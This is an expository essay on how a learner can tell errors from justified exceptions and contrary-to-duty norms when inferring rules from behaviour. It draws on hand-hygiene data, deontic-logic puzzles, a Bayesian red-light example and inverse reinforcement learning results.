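# Telling justified exceptions from demonstrator error when learning rules from behaviour

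## Four explanations for a broken rule

Norm learning means inferring rules from the behaviour of those who live under them. A norm is a rule about what an agent must, must not or may do, and agents can break it. People learn many norms by observation. According to *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, a paper on what robots would need to acquire human norms, children infer norms from other people's behaviour from the age of two or three, and explicit instruction is fairly rare. Logicians, psychologists and computer scientists all study norm learning. In each field, the learner watches one or more demonstrators, the people or agents whose behaviour is the evidence, and infers the rule that seems to govern them.

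A departure is any observed behaviour that does not fit the rule the learner currently believes. Suppose a learner has watched the nurses on a hospital ward for a week and believes that they must wash their hands before entering a patient's room. If a nurse then walks in without washing, her entry is a departure, and it has four possible explanations.

She may have made an error: she forgot, say, and would not defend what she did. The learner should then keep its rule unchanged.

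The patient inside may instead have stopped breathing, which would be a justified exception because the rule does not bind in an emergency. The nurse has violated nothing, and the learner should add the exception to its rule. A rule that holds by default but gives way to exceptions is called defeasible. The World Health Organization (WHO) comes close to recognising the emergency exception in its *Hand Hygiene Technical Reference Manual* (2009), which tells observers not to record compliance during emergency treatment because emergencies do not reflect standard care. This keeps emergencies out of the statistics but does not establish that the duty lapses. The manual does grant one clear exception elsewhere. After contact with body fluids, a worker who has to carry equipment away for processing may delay cleaning her hands, provided she touches only that equipment until she does.

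A third possibility is that the nurse entered unwashed to make up for an earlier breach. Suppose she left the last patient without washing, and the ward expects anyone who has missed a wash to make it up at the nearest basin, which is in this room. Logicians call this a contrary-to-duty norm, meaning one that applies once another norm has been violated. The learner should keep the washing rule and add a second norm triggered by a missed wash. If it recorded a plain exception instead, it would leave out the missed wash and conclude that nurses may enter unwashed whenever a room has a basin.

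Finally, the learner may have the wrong rule. WHO requires workers to clean their hands before touching a patient, which they may do on entering the patient's surroundings, while approaching, or immediately before the touch. In one of the manual's examples, a worker enters a shared room pushing a file trolley, draws back a curtain, cleans her hands and then shakes the patient's hand. Our learner would log a departure even though the worker did everything right, so it should replace its rule.

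Three of these explanations resemble ones given for exceptions to ordinary generalisations. *Know your exceptions* (Sacco, Bozzato and Kutz, 2024) lists three possibilities when a case does not fit a generalisation that should cover it: the generalisation is false and the case is a counter-example, the case is faulty, or both are correct and the case is an exception. Its example of a faulty case is a student whose identity number somebody registered wrongly, so the fault may lie in the record. The record should be checked on the ward too, since the nurse may have washed their hands out of sight. WHO forbids observers to assume that an unseen action took place, and if they missed what a worker did before approaching a patient, they must not record that moment at all. The scheme has no counterpart to the contrary-to-duty response, which follows a breach, because a bird that does not fly has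 not breached anything.

### Kinds of demonstrator error

A patient observer can distinguish several kinds of error. *Classification of Human Failure in Chemical Plants*, the UK Health and Safety Executive's scheme for industrial accidents, separates unintended slips, lapses and mistakes from violations, meaning deliberate wrongdoing. For a norm learner, it is more useful to call any departure from a rule that applied a violation, whether or not the demonstrator meant it. The four kinds of error that matter most are slips, ignorance, weakness of will and inability to comply.

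Slips are scattered. A nurse washes her hands on most occasions but misses one after an interruption, and may turn back when she notices. Ignorance produces a more regular pattern. A nurse who has never heard that she must also wash after touching a bed rail will omit that wash every time, in full view of her colleagues, until somebody tells her. To a learner, this looks very much like a ward without such a rule. Weakness of will shows when compliance is difficult or temptation is near, such as at the end of a long shift. Inability arises when circumstances prevent compliance, such as when a dispenser is empty. Because it coincides with a visible feature of the situation, a learner can easily mistake it for an exception.

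*Application of a theoretical framework for behavior change* gives some evidence of how common these explanations are. It uses data from a trial in 13 English and Welsh hospitals, in which ward coordinators watched staff for 20 minutes and then asked on the spot about any missed hand-cleaning. Of 207 explanations, 87 concerned memory, attention or decision-making and 55 concerned knowledge. A summary of the same results in *Hand(y) hygiene insights* puts lack of time or products at 9%. On these figures, slips and ignorance account for most lapses. But staff were answering a colleague who had just seen the lapse, and forgetting is easier to admit than not bothering, so weakness of will is probably more common than the count suggests.

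A learner can model the cause of an error instead of treating every departure as random noise. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) does this for a related problem, learning preferences. Its models allow for agents who have false beliefs or who make plans and later abandon them. In one example, a walker's route makes no sense whether she prefers the vegetarian café or the doughnut shop, but it does make sense if she failed to foresee that she would change her mind. A random-noise model could also account for the walk, but it would not predict where the next lapse will occur.

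Counting cannot replace this kind of reasoning. In *Nurses Practice of Hand Hygiene in Hiwot Fana Specialized University Hospital*, observers in eastern Ethiopia recorded 3,902 moments that called for hand-cleaning and saw it happen at 18.7% of them. *Causes of Non-Compliance of Hand Hygiene Using a Covert Observation Methodology* (El-Saed, Alshamrani, Noushad and colleagues, 2019) reports non-compliance at 54.1% of 5,680 moments among 502 health workers in Riyadh, who were observed secretly because staff tend to comply more when they know they are being watched. To keep the washing rule in the Ethiopian hospital, a learner would need a noise tolerance (the share of departures it accepts without changing its rule) above 81%, and at that level it would keep almost any rule.

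Arguably, a rule so widely ignored is no longer a norm. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* provisionally defines a norm as an instruction that enough members of a community follow and demand of one another. Hand-cleaning, with 18.7% compliance, does badly on the first condition but may still meet the second. What the learner should conclude then depends on whether it is trying to learn the hospital's rule or the ward's custom, and behaviour alone does not determine that.

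### Writing norms and behaviour down

Deontic logic, the logic of norms, sorts them into obligations, prohibitions and permissions. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a thesis on agents that learn to follow norms, gives the usual translations between them. An act is forbidden exactly when omitting it is obligatory, and permitted exactly when omitting it is not obligatory. "Do not enter unwashed" and "wash before entering" therefore express the same norm. Norms can also be conditional, as in "wash if you are about to touch a patient".

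*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) treats strong permissions, which are explicit rather than implied by the absence of a prohibition, as exceptions to obligations and prohibitions. The order in which an authority issues its norms can also matter. In *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026), a later obligation that falls inside an earlier prohibition adds an exception to it. A later prohibition that covers the whole of an earlier obligation defeats that obligation completely, which corresponds to replacing a rule.

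The learner's evidence comes as traces. A trace is the recorded sequence of states and actions in one stretch of behaviour, for example: walk down the corridor, wash, enter, touch the patient. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for statements about such sequences, and *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017) uses it to write norms that depend on context. Three of its operators are enough for the ward. "Next p" holds if p is true at the following step, "eventually p" if p is true at some step still to come, and "always p" if p is true at every step. The learner's original rule becomes:

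always (next *enter* → *wash*)

At every step, if the nurse enters a room at the next step, she washes at this one. A trace that runs "corridor, enter" makes the formula false. An exception goes into the condition:

always ((next *enter* and not *emergency*) → *wash*)

During an emergency the condition fails, so the formula stays true whatever the nurse does. A contrary-to-duty norm has the breach itself as its condition:

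always (*missed wash* → eventually *wash*)

If a rule requires the nurse to wash "eventually", an observer can never be sure the nurse has broken it, because the nurse might wash after the recording stops. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) avoids this problem by giving obligations a deadline, such as paying a cleaner within the next 30 steps.

*Thou Shalt is not You Will* (2014) presents a paradox that arises when obligations, permissions and contrary-to-duty obligations interact, and concludes that linear temporal logic might not be suitable for real-life norms. Alechina and Dastani (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the paradox defeats only one translation, in which "obligatory" becomes "always true" and "permitted" becomes "eventually true". Their reply seems right, but the learner can infer from a false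 formula only that a departure has occurred. Whether the departure was a violation or an exception is a separate, deontic question.

### Too strict and too loose

A learned norm is too strict if it forbids behaviours that the true norm allows, and too loose if it allows behaviours that the true norm forbids. Precision and recall, two measures used to test classifiers, quantify these errors. Precision is the share of behaviours forbidden by the learned norm that the true norm also forbids. Recall is the share of behaviours forbidden by the true norm that the learned norm also forbids. Suppose there are 20 ways to approach a bed with unwashed hands, and the true norm forbids 8 and allows 12.

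| Learned norm | Behaviours it forbids | Of these, really forbidden | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too strict | 20 | 8 | 40% | 100% |
| Too loose | 4 | 4 | 100% | 50% |
| Too strict and too loose | 10 | 6 | 60% | 75% |

A norm can be too strict in some cases and too loose in others, as the last row shows, so neither precision nor recall means much without the other. Which of the two each error lowers depends on what the researcher measures. If they measure how well a learner identifies *allowed* behaviour, strictness lowers recall and looseness lowers precision.

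Both failures can come from assuming that demonstrators never break a norm. Scheutz and Little describe a learner that makes this assumption in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*. If the learner has seen only one action in a state, it treats that action as obligatory. If it then sees a different action there, it reclassifies both as permitted. It treats actions it has never seen as forbidden.

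They tried this in a simulated supermarket, with 1,000 demonstrations of walking to the shopping baskets. Of the 349 squares in which the learner had something to decide, it found an obligatory move in 278. But none of the twelve norms the simulation monitors, which include bans on shoplifting and on collisions, governs which way a shopper walks to the baskets. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that a supposed obligation may just be the best action available. The learned obligations are far too strict as an account of the shop's norms, but the strictness was useful for their purpose, because the learner had fewer choices to explore and mastered the task much faster.

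The same procedure would learn too loose a rule on the ward. If a hundred nurses washed their hands and one forgot, it would treat washing as optional. The supermarket experiment did not expose this weakness because its demonstrator was trained with penalties for every violation.

*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* points out that when people comply with a prohibition, there is usually nothing to see. A learner that relies on behaviour therefore has to guess which absent actions are forbidden and which are merely unpopular. Sanctions, meaning visible disapproval or punishment, can help, but only once somebody has broken the norm.

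The two failures harm different people. A rule that is too strict takes time from the person who obeys it and from anyone waiting for her. WHO puts an alcohol rub at 20 to 30 seconds and a soap wash at 40 to 60, so twenty needless rubs in a shift take seven to ten minutes away from patients. In an emergency, a patient could die because a nurse had learned the rule without its exception. If the rule is too loose, patients are at risk of infection. WHO reported in 2009 that infections acquired in care complicate 5 to 10% of acute hospital admissions in developed countries, and that the proportion of infected patients can exceed 25% in developing countries.

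Neither consequence is easy to see in the traces. An infection appears days later, and nothing connects it to a particular missed wash. A learner that obeys an over-strict rule never tries the harmless act it has ruled out, so its own experience will not correct the rule.

### Comparing explanations

Bayes' rule in odds form tells a learner how far an observation should move it from one explanation towards another:

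odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if one explanation is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. Say the learner thinks a slip is four times as likely as an exception, so the odds on an exception are 1 to 4. It then notices an alarm light above the door. If such a light is twelve times as likely when the entry is an exception as when it is a slip, the odds become 12 to 4, or 3 to 1 in favour of an exception. An observation that is equally likely under both explanations leaves the odds unchanged, however often the learner repeats it. The calculation also compares only the explanations the learner has thought of, so if "my rule is wrong" is not among them, no amount of evidence will add it.

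## A fence at a cottage: exception or violation

A white fence outside a holiday cottage may be an exception or a violation, and you can't tell which from the fence alone. The example comes from the logicians Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot, whose 1997 chapter *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations* restates the regulations from their earlier papers. The basic norm is a ban: "There must be no fence." A colour rule follows: "If there is a fence, it must be a white fence." The last rule is a seaside clause: "If the cottage is by the sea, there may be a fence." Prakken and Sergot intend the colour rule as a contrary-to-duty norm, for owners who have broken the ban, and the seaside clause as an exception to the ban.

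Suppose two owners put up identical white fences, one inland and one by the sea. The seaside owner has violated no rule, because the ban does not apply to her cottage. The inland owner has obeyed the colour rule but violated the ban, and must pay any fine for that violation.

| Cottage | Ban on fences | Colour rule | Fine for having a fence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inland, no fence | Obeyed | Not triggered | No |
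| Inland, white fence | Violated | Obeyed | Yes |
| Inland, green fence | Violated | Violated | Yes |
| By the sea, white fence | Does not apply | Obeyed, if it applies | No |

A learner that sees only the fences can learn a rule that is too loose or too strict. If it decides that the inland fence is allowed because it is white, it will learn the looser rule "no fence unless it is white". If it decides that the seaside owner has broken the rules, it will keep the stricter rule "no fence anywhere". Recording each cottage's location helps only if the learner also works out that the exception depends on location, not colour.

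### Chisholm's puzzle

The philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 how hard it is to write such rules down. His puzzle concerns a man called Jones, and *Contrary-to-duty Obligations* (Repplinger, 2010) sets it out in symbols. Let *g* stand for "Jones goes to help his neighbours", *t* for "Jones tells them he is coming" and O for "it ought to be that".

1. Jones ought to go: O *g*
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them: O(*g* → *t*)
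3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them: not *g* → O(not *t*)
4. Jones does not go: not *g*

These statements seem consistent, and none of them seems to follow from the others. In standard deontic logic, however, they lead to a contradiction in three steps:

- If *g* ought to be the case, and it ought to be that *g* leads to *t*, then *t* ought to be the case. Statements 1 and 2 therefore give O *t*: Jones ought to tell his neighbours.
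- Statement 4 meets the condition in statement 3, which gives O(not *t*): Jones ought not to tell them.
- The logic does not allow O *t* and O(not *t*) to hold together.

Rewriting statement 3 as O(not *g* → not *t*) removes the contradiction but makes the statement empty. In standard deontic logic, something ought to be the case if it is true in every ideal world, meaning every possible situation in which all is as it should be. Jones goes in all of them, so any claim beginning "if he does not go" is automatically true there. "If he does not go, he tells them" would be as obligatory as "if he does not go, he does not tell them". Rewriting statement 2 as *g* → O *t* fails in a similar way, because it then follows simply from Jones staying at home.

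The cottage regulations lead to a contradiction in fewer steps. A white fence is a fence, so if there ought to be a white fence, there ought to be a fence, which contradicts the ban. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* groups the proposed solutions by what they change, such as the ought operator, the conditional, or the treatment of time. Solutions that separate the duties in time may help with Jones, whose duty to go might lapse once it is too late. They do not help at the cottage, where the owner violates the ban and obeys the colour rule simultaneously for as long as the fence stands.

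Prakken and Sergot trace the failure to dividing worlds into only ideal and non-ideal. They turn to an older family of logics that ranks worlds from better to worse. For an inland cottage, having no fence ranks highest, a white fence comes next and a fence of another colour comes last. The ban holds because the best world overall has no fence, and the colour rule holds because the best of the worlds with a fence has a white one. Since each norm concerns a different set of worlds, they do not contradict each other.

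In these logics, the colour rule and the presence of a fence do not together imply an unconditional obligation to have a white fence. This is the right result, because the inland owner still ought to have no fence at all. The colour rule guides him only while he takes the fence as given, and taking it as given does not lift the ban.

Prakken and Sergot imagine a code that forbids killing and offering cigarettes, but tells anyone who kills to offer the victim a cigarette first. If the ban on cigarettes was meant to cover killings too, the instruction conflicts with it. A ranking of worlds does not detect this conflict, and they only sketch a logic that would. A learner faces the same difficulty when it sees someone break one norm and must decide which others still bind that person.

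### Cancelled or overshadowed

Some logicians have tried to treat contrary-to-duty norms as exceptions. In proposals that Prakken and Sergot attribute to McCarty and to Ryu and Lee, once someone violates the primary norm, the secondary norm blocks it. At the cottage, the colour rule would block the ban as soon as a fence went up, which would avoid the contradiction.

Prakken and Sergot object that this also removes the violation. If the colour rule defeats the ban, the inland owner with a white fence has broken no rule and there is no basis for fining him. They add that an exception involves weighing two principles and letting one prevail, whereas the ban and the colour rule both apply and nobody has to choose between them. The proposals seem unable to justify the fine without bringing the ban back into force.

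Van der Torre and Tan (1995), in *Cancelling and overshadowing*, name the two effects. In overridden defeasibility, one conditional obligation cancels another. The seaside clause cancels the ban in this way, although the clause is strictly a permission. In factual defeasibility, violating an obligation overshadows it. An overshadowed ban is still in force, but it no longer guides what the owner does about the fence he is keeping.

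Van der Torre and Tan's 1997 chapter, *The many faces of defeasibility in defeasible deontic logic*, further divides overriding into strong and weak. Their later paper, *An Update Semantics for Prima Facie Obligations*, explains that strong overriding can cancel an obligation completely, while weak overriding leaves it with some force. For example, someone who has promised to attend a birthday party should miss it to save a drowning child, but the promise remains a prima facie duty, meaning one that binds unless a stronger duty outweighs it. Van der Torre and Tan also recognise conflict defeasibility, in which equally strong obligations collide, such as "be polite" and "be honest".

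Their own test case has the same structure as the cottage. You should not speed; to prevent a disaster, you should speed; and if you speed, you should do so safely. A driver is speeding safely. Has she violated the ban, or is she an exception to it? Van der Torre and Tan call this the diagnostic problem, and their logic solves it by ranking preferences between situations:

- The ban prefers not speeding to speeding, with rank 1.
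- The disaster rule prefers speeding when a disaster threatens. Because it conflicts with the ban, it receives rank 2 and prevails.
- The safety rule prefers safe speeding to unsafe speeding. It conflicts with neither of the others, so it stays at rank 1 and cancels nothing.

The driver has violated a duty if every situation still open to her is worse than some situation she has ruled out. If she speeds on an ordinary road, she has violated a duty, because not speeding would have been better. If she speeds when a disaster threatens, she has not, because not speeding would have been worse. But if she created the threat herself, she has violated a duty after all, since people should not escape their duties by creating exceptions.

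The solution assumes complete knowledge of the circumstances, including whether a disaster threatens. A learner watching from the roadside usually lacks that knowledge. The logic gives the right verdict for each set of facts, but the learner cannot use it to work out which facts hold.

### Norms that acquire exceptions

People often announce a norm first and its exceptions later. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2024) models a listener who updates their beliefs about a speaker's norms after each statement. Prohibitions pass down to more specific acts, so a listener who hears "do not cook" infers that cooking vegetables is forbidden too. Obligations pass up to more general acts, so "wear a helmet" implies "wear head protection". Both inferences are defeasible, meaning that later information can override them.

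Order matters for permissions as it does for obligations. If a speaker forbids cooking on Monday and then says that helping to cook in the morning is optional, helping on Monday morning is allowed but other cooking stays forbidden. If the ban comes second, it cancels the permission.

In the cottage example, the calculus handles the seaside clause correctly if the ban comes first, but if the clause comes first, the ban cancels it. That makes sense when a speaker has changed her mind, but not for regulations printed on a single sheet, where nobody would expect the order to matter. The logic of van der Torre and Tan suits a printed code better. It allows only orderings in which no rule is cancelled, so the general rule comes first and the specific one overrides it.

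Olson and colleagues do not discuss contrary-to-duty norms, but one can apply their axioms to the colour rule. Suppose the regulations forbid putting up a fence and later require putting up a white one if there is a fence. Because putting up a white fence is a way of putting up a fence, the later obligation defeats the ban wherever there is a fence, just as the seaside clause defeats it wherever there is sea. The inland owner then no longer violates the ban, as in the proposals that Prakken and Sergot reject. If the modeller instead writes the colour rule as a duty to *paint* an existing fence, the two norms concern unrelated acts and the ban survives. The result therefore depends on how the modeller describes the act, which is a fragile basis for deciding whether a fine is due.

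The calculus also learns from what people say and treats their statements as reliable, so it does not need to distinguish errors from exceptions in their behaviour. *A Formal Theory of Norms* (Olson, 2025) allows for ambiguity and unreliable speakers when inferring the norms of a whole population, but its evidence is still testimony.

### What a learner could observe

If what people owe after a norm is cancelled differs from what they owe after it is violated, their later behaviour should differ too. The predictions below are inferences from the logic, which its authors did not test on observed behaviour. The last column covers the possibility that the learner was wrong to think there was a ban at all.

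| Sign | Exception: ban cancelled | Breach: ban violated | No ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | None owed | Likely if the owner accepts the ban | None |
| Repair | Fence stays as it is | Owner paints it white or removes it | Fence stays as it is |
| Concealment | No reason to hide it | Some reason to hide it | No reason to hide it |
| Sanction | No fine | Fine, even for a white fence | No fine |
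| Next time | Builds again by the sea | Avoids building inland | Builds anywhere |

Sanctions are the most direct evidence of whether a fence is an exception or a violation, since the fine distinguishes the two white fences in Prakken and Sergot's example. But a missing fine proves little because the inspector may not have visited, and a learner may need to see many fences before the pattern of fines is informative.

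Whether someone apologises is a less reliable sign of a violation than it seems. The guest who missed the party to save a child will probably apologise, although she did the right thing, because her promise still had some force. Prakken and Sergot describe someone who wrongly mentions a friend's personal problem in conversation. That person may have reasons to apologise but also reasons to say nothing more about it, so the lack of an apology would not show that mentioning the problem was acceptable.

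The learner must also keep the apology separate from the original duty. In standard deontic logic, a broken promise can produce a combined duty to keep the promise and to apologise for breaking it, which Prakken and Sergot call the pragmatic oddity. Governatori and Rotolo, in *A Computational Model for Pragmatic Oddity*, avoid it by combining obligations only when each is independent of any violation of the others. Without this restriction, a learner might conclude that the ideal guest both attends the party and apologises for being absent.

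A learner can infer more from repair when it can compare cases. Read literally, the colour rule covers every fence, including those by the sea, but as a contrary-to-duty norm it covers only fences that break the ban. If inland fences are all white while seaside fences come in many colours and nobody objects, the colour rule probably applies only to fences that break the ban. If seaside fences are all white too, the owners may just prefer white.

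Concealment suggests that the owner expects disapproval, but people also hide things for privacy. Concealment can't help identify an owner who has never heard of the ban, because he would leave a green fence in plain view. Once someone tells him the rule, he should take the fence down or paint it, whereas a seaside owner can explain that her cottage is by the sea.

What people do next time depends on the kind of exception. Van der Torre and Tan mention a version of the cottage rules in which owners with a dog should have a white fence. Under strong overriding, buying a dog violates nothing, even if the owner bought it to get a fence. Under weak overriding, creating the conflict between the rules is itself a failing, so a conscientious owner would avoid it. An owner who avoids the conflict next time therefore doesn't, by that alone, show that the earlier departure from the rule was a violation.

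The table shows that an exception and a missing ban predict the same behaviour by the sea. To tell them apart, the learner has to check whether people inland, where the ban would still apply, put up fences and what happens to them if they do.

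## A driver at a red light: what observation can settle

Suppose a learner believes that red means stop, and it watches an ambulance driver approach a red light 100 times. She stops 92 times, always with her siren off, and drives through eight times, always with it on. This example is invented, as are all the numbers about the driver below.

The learner compares two explanations. The first is that she follows the rule "stop" with an 8% slip rate, so the departures are random errors. The second is that she follows the rule "stop unless the siren is on" with a 1% slip rate, so the departures are justified exceptions, and she would drive through 99% of the time when the siren is on. The probability of the whole record under either explanation is a product of 100 numbers, so it is easier to add their natural logarithms. This sum is the log-likelihood, and the explanation whose log-likelihood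 is closer to zero fits better.

- Slips only: 8 × ln 0.08 + 92 × ln 0.92 = −20.2 − 7.7 = −27.9
- Siren exception: 100 × ln 0.99 = −1.0

A gap of 26.9 means that the record is about 470 billion times more probable if the exception exists. The slip explanation accounts for the number of departures, since eight is the most likely number of slips in 100 approaches at that rate, but it can't explain where they fall. There are about 186 billion ways to pick eight approaches out of 100, and only one of them gives the eight with a siren.

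The learner may have noticed the siren only after looking at the record, and with enough features to choose from, one will often fit by chance. But even if the learner had started with 200 possible exceptions and given each a prior probability 1,800 times lower than that of no exception, the odds would still favour the siren exception over no exception by about 260 million to one. The siren exception would also fit better if the driver used it only half the time it applied, with a log-likelihood of −6.5 compared with −27.9 for no exception.

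A learner that simply tolerated 10% of departures would never make this comparison. It would keep "stop" unchanged, which is too strict for ambulances.

### A single departure

A different record has 99 stops and one departure, with a slip rate of 1%. Before watching, the learner assigns a 90% probability to the rule having no exception. It spreads the other 10% evenly over 200 candidate exceptions, such as "unless a police officer waves you on" or "unless the light is faulty". Forty of these conditions held at the departure and at no other approach, and the other 160 never held.

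| Explanation | Prior | Probability of the departure | Prior × probability | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exception, so a slip | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.0090 | 30.4% |
| One of the 160 exceptions that never held, so a slip | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.0008 | 2.7% |
| One of the 40 exceptions that held | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.0198 | 66.9% |

The 99 stops are equally probable under all three explanations, so they don't favour any of them. The probability that one of the 40 matching exceptions is real is now about 67%, but each exception has a probability of only 1.7%. The learner has good reason to suspect an exception but cannot tell which one.

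If one of the 40 conditions holds at the next red light, the learner should therefore still stop. But it should not dismiss the first departure as a slip, because the list of candidates makes a second departure much more informative. If only one of the 200 conditions holds during the second departure, and it is among the 40, its probability rises from 1.7% to about 63%.

These figures depend heavily on the slip rate. If it were 5% instead of 1%, the same departure would give the 40 candidates a combined probability of only 28%. Fixing a learner's compliance rate in advance therefore partly determines what it will conclude from its observations.

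### A different rule, or a rule for afterwards

Both calculations assume that the rule is "stop". If the rule is "give way", the driver may have been stopping because other traffic was crossing. Both rules require her to stop at a busy junction, so the learner should watch what she does at red lights when the junction is empty. If she regularly drives through, her departure from "stop" was ordinary compliance with "give way", and the learner should adopt that rule instead.

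If the driver stops even when the junction is empty, the rule "stop" becomes more probable, but a cautious driver might stop anyway. If a driver who only has to give way would stop at an empty junction half the time, each stop favours "stop" by about 2 to 1, and ten stops favour it by about 900 to 1.

There may also be a contrary-to-duty norm: "having entered on red, clear the junction." A driver who has slipped past the light should not brake in the middle of the crossing traffic. To find this norm, the learner has to watch what follows the departure. If drivers who enter on red keep going until they are across, and other drivers hoot at those who stop halfway, it can add:

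always (*entered on red* → next *clear the junction*)

As with the white fence, obeying this norm does not excuse the earlier breach. Clearing the junction also does not show that a breach occurred, since an ambulance that entered lawfully should clear it too.

A learner that misses this norm can also count one decision as several pieces of evidence. If it records the driver's position every second, a three-second crossing looks like three departures. Treating these as independent would raise the probability of a matching exception from 67% to over 99.9%.

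### Why behaviour and simplicity are not enough

The siren record is harder to interpret. Suppose there is no exception, but the driver becomes reckless whenever her siren is on and drives through 99% of the time. This explanation also has a log-likelihood of −1.0. It predicts the same behaviour as the exception at every future red light, so watching her for longer will not distinguish the two.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove a general result of this kind in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They study inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's preferences from its behaviour. They split the agent into a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the agent's irrationality. The observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer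 both parts. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because the planner might ignore the reward function and produce that behaviour anyway.

The usual remedy is Occam's razor: prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward function. They then construct three absurd explanations from the behaviour itself:

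- The agent wants nothing. Every action scores zero, and the planner produces the behaviour anyway.
- The agent wants to do exactly what it does. The action it takes in each situation scores 1, every other action scores 0, and the planner picks the highest score.
- The agent wants to avoid doing what it does. The action it takes scores −1, every other action scores 0, and the planner picks the lowest score.

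Any explanation that fits the behaviour must contain enough information to generate it. The absurd explanations need only a few more instructions, so they are nearly as short as possible. Simplicity also fails to separate a sensible explanation from one in which the agent has the opposite goal and chooses the actions that serve it worst. Reversing both the goal and the planning leaves the behaviour unchanged and barely lengthens the program.

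In one of their examples, Alice calls Bob's bet at poker. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she has the better hand. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. She makes the same call even though these goals are opposites. How she reached the decision might reveal which goal she has, but only if the observer knows what each step in her reasoning represents.

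Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd explanations are close to the minimum length, but they only conjecture that the sensible explanation is much longer. They expect it to be longer because it must specify how strongly each bias affects each decision, and because people disagree about what counts as rational.

The correct explanation of a person's behaviour could be long and still be the shortest available. This would be so if the shortest program for her behaviour worked by combining her real goals with her real biases. The absurd explanations would have to include that program and would be slightly longer, so Occam's razor would favour the correct one. But the difference would be only a few instructions, and a different programming language could reverse it.

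Other measures of simplicity do not help much. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the problem remains if running time counts as well as length. Limiting the complexity of the planner or the reward function does not solve it either, since each absurd explanation makes one of them trivial. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three absurd explanations, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect other bad explanations to meet that requirement.

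### From rewards to norms

Armstrong and Mindermann do not discuss norms, but their construction still works if we replace the reward function with a norm and the planner with the driver's way of responding to norms. The absurd explanations of the siren record are then that she follows no norm and just happens to drive this way, that a norm requires exactly what she did at each of the 100 approaches, or that a norm requires the reverse and she broke it every time.

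Permissions make the problem worse, because a driver who never uses a permission behaves just like one who does not have it. Even a perfectly rational demonstrator can therefore lead the learner to infer a rule that is too strict.

Norms are easier to identify than private wants because there is often evidence of them outside the demonstrator's head. The learner can read the traffic law or see whom the police fine. But a fine is evidence of a violation only if the police mostly fine violations. The same argument applies to their behaviour, so to use fines as evidence, the learner must assume something about the police that it cannot learn by watching them.

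The difference between a justified exception and an error matters once the learner has to drive the ambulance or decide whether to discipline the driver. A learner that only wants to predict what she will do can ignore it, since "reckless with a siren" and "allowed through with a siren" lead to the same prediction.

### Later results

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, examine how much an observer can infer about an agent's reward if it knows how the agent's goals produce its behaviour. They consider three standard models, one in which the agent always acts optimally and two in which it acts optimally with some randomness. The two random models leave little ambiguity about the reward as long as the environment stays the same, but none of the three guarantees that the inferred reward will lead to good behaviour in a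 new environment. Skalse and Abate also prove that once the model of behaviour is fixed, a built-in preference for certain rewards, such as simpler ones, does not remove this kind of ambiguity.

Small mistakes in the observer's model of the agent can cause large errors in the inferred reward. In the worst case, if the observer is even slightly wrong about how much the agent discounts later rewards, the reward it infers may be almost unrelated to the true one. Skalse and Abate cite 2021 experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan in which wrong models of human irrationality led to large errors, but better models reduced them.

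Demonstrators may also still be learning, and an observer may know only that a demonstrator's average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) show that such an observer can learn which action is best but is not guaranteed to learn how much worse the others are. This matters for norms because a trainee who gradually settles into stopping at red might have learned that driving through is forbidden, or just that it is unwise. The observer can recover the size of the differences if it assumes that mistakes that lose more reward are rarer, according to a known formula, and that the trainee's estimates of the rewards become accurate over time.

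Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study the problem closest to the siren problem. A user repeatedly chooses between options with uncertain payoffs, such as slot machines, while an observer sees her choices but not the payoffs. If she fails to notice a fifth of her wins, a machine that pays out half the time seems to her to pay out 40% of the time, so she behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose machine does pay out 40% of the time. No method based on choices alone can reliably tell the two users apart.

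An observer can detect some biases by intervening. A user with confirmation bias discounts evidence against what she already believes. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer can detect this by making her favourite machine fail many times in a row, because an unbiased user will abandon it, while a biased user who was confident enough at the start will keep using it. The test does not work on the user who overlooks some of her wins, because she notices every failure. It is an open question whether an observer could detect confirmation bias without intervening.

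A norm learner would have trouble adapting this test, because it would have to fine the driver for using her siren lawfully and see whether she began stopping at red lights. A careful driver would begin stopping, and so would learn a rule that does not exist.

Some results show that an observer can recover the reward exactly under an added assumption. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one from van der Laan and colleagues (2026), which is that the observer already knows of a way of behaving whose expected reward is zero in every situation. The observer can then measure the other rewards relative to that zero.

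### Specifying the errors

Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumptions" for the beliefs an observer needs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People often agree about each other's irrationality, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share such assumptions.

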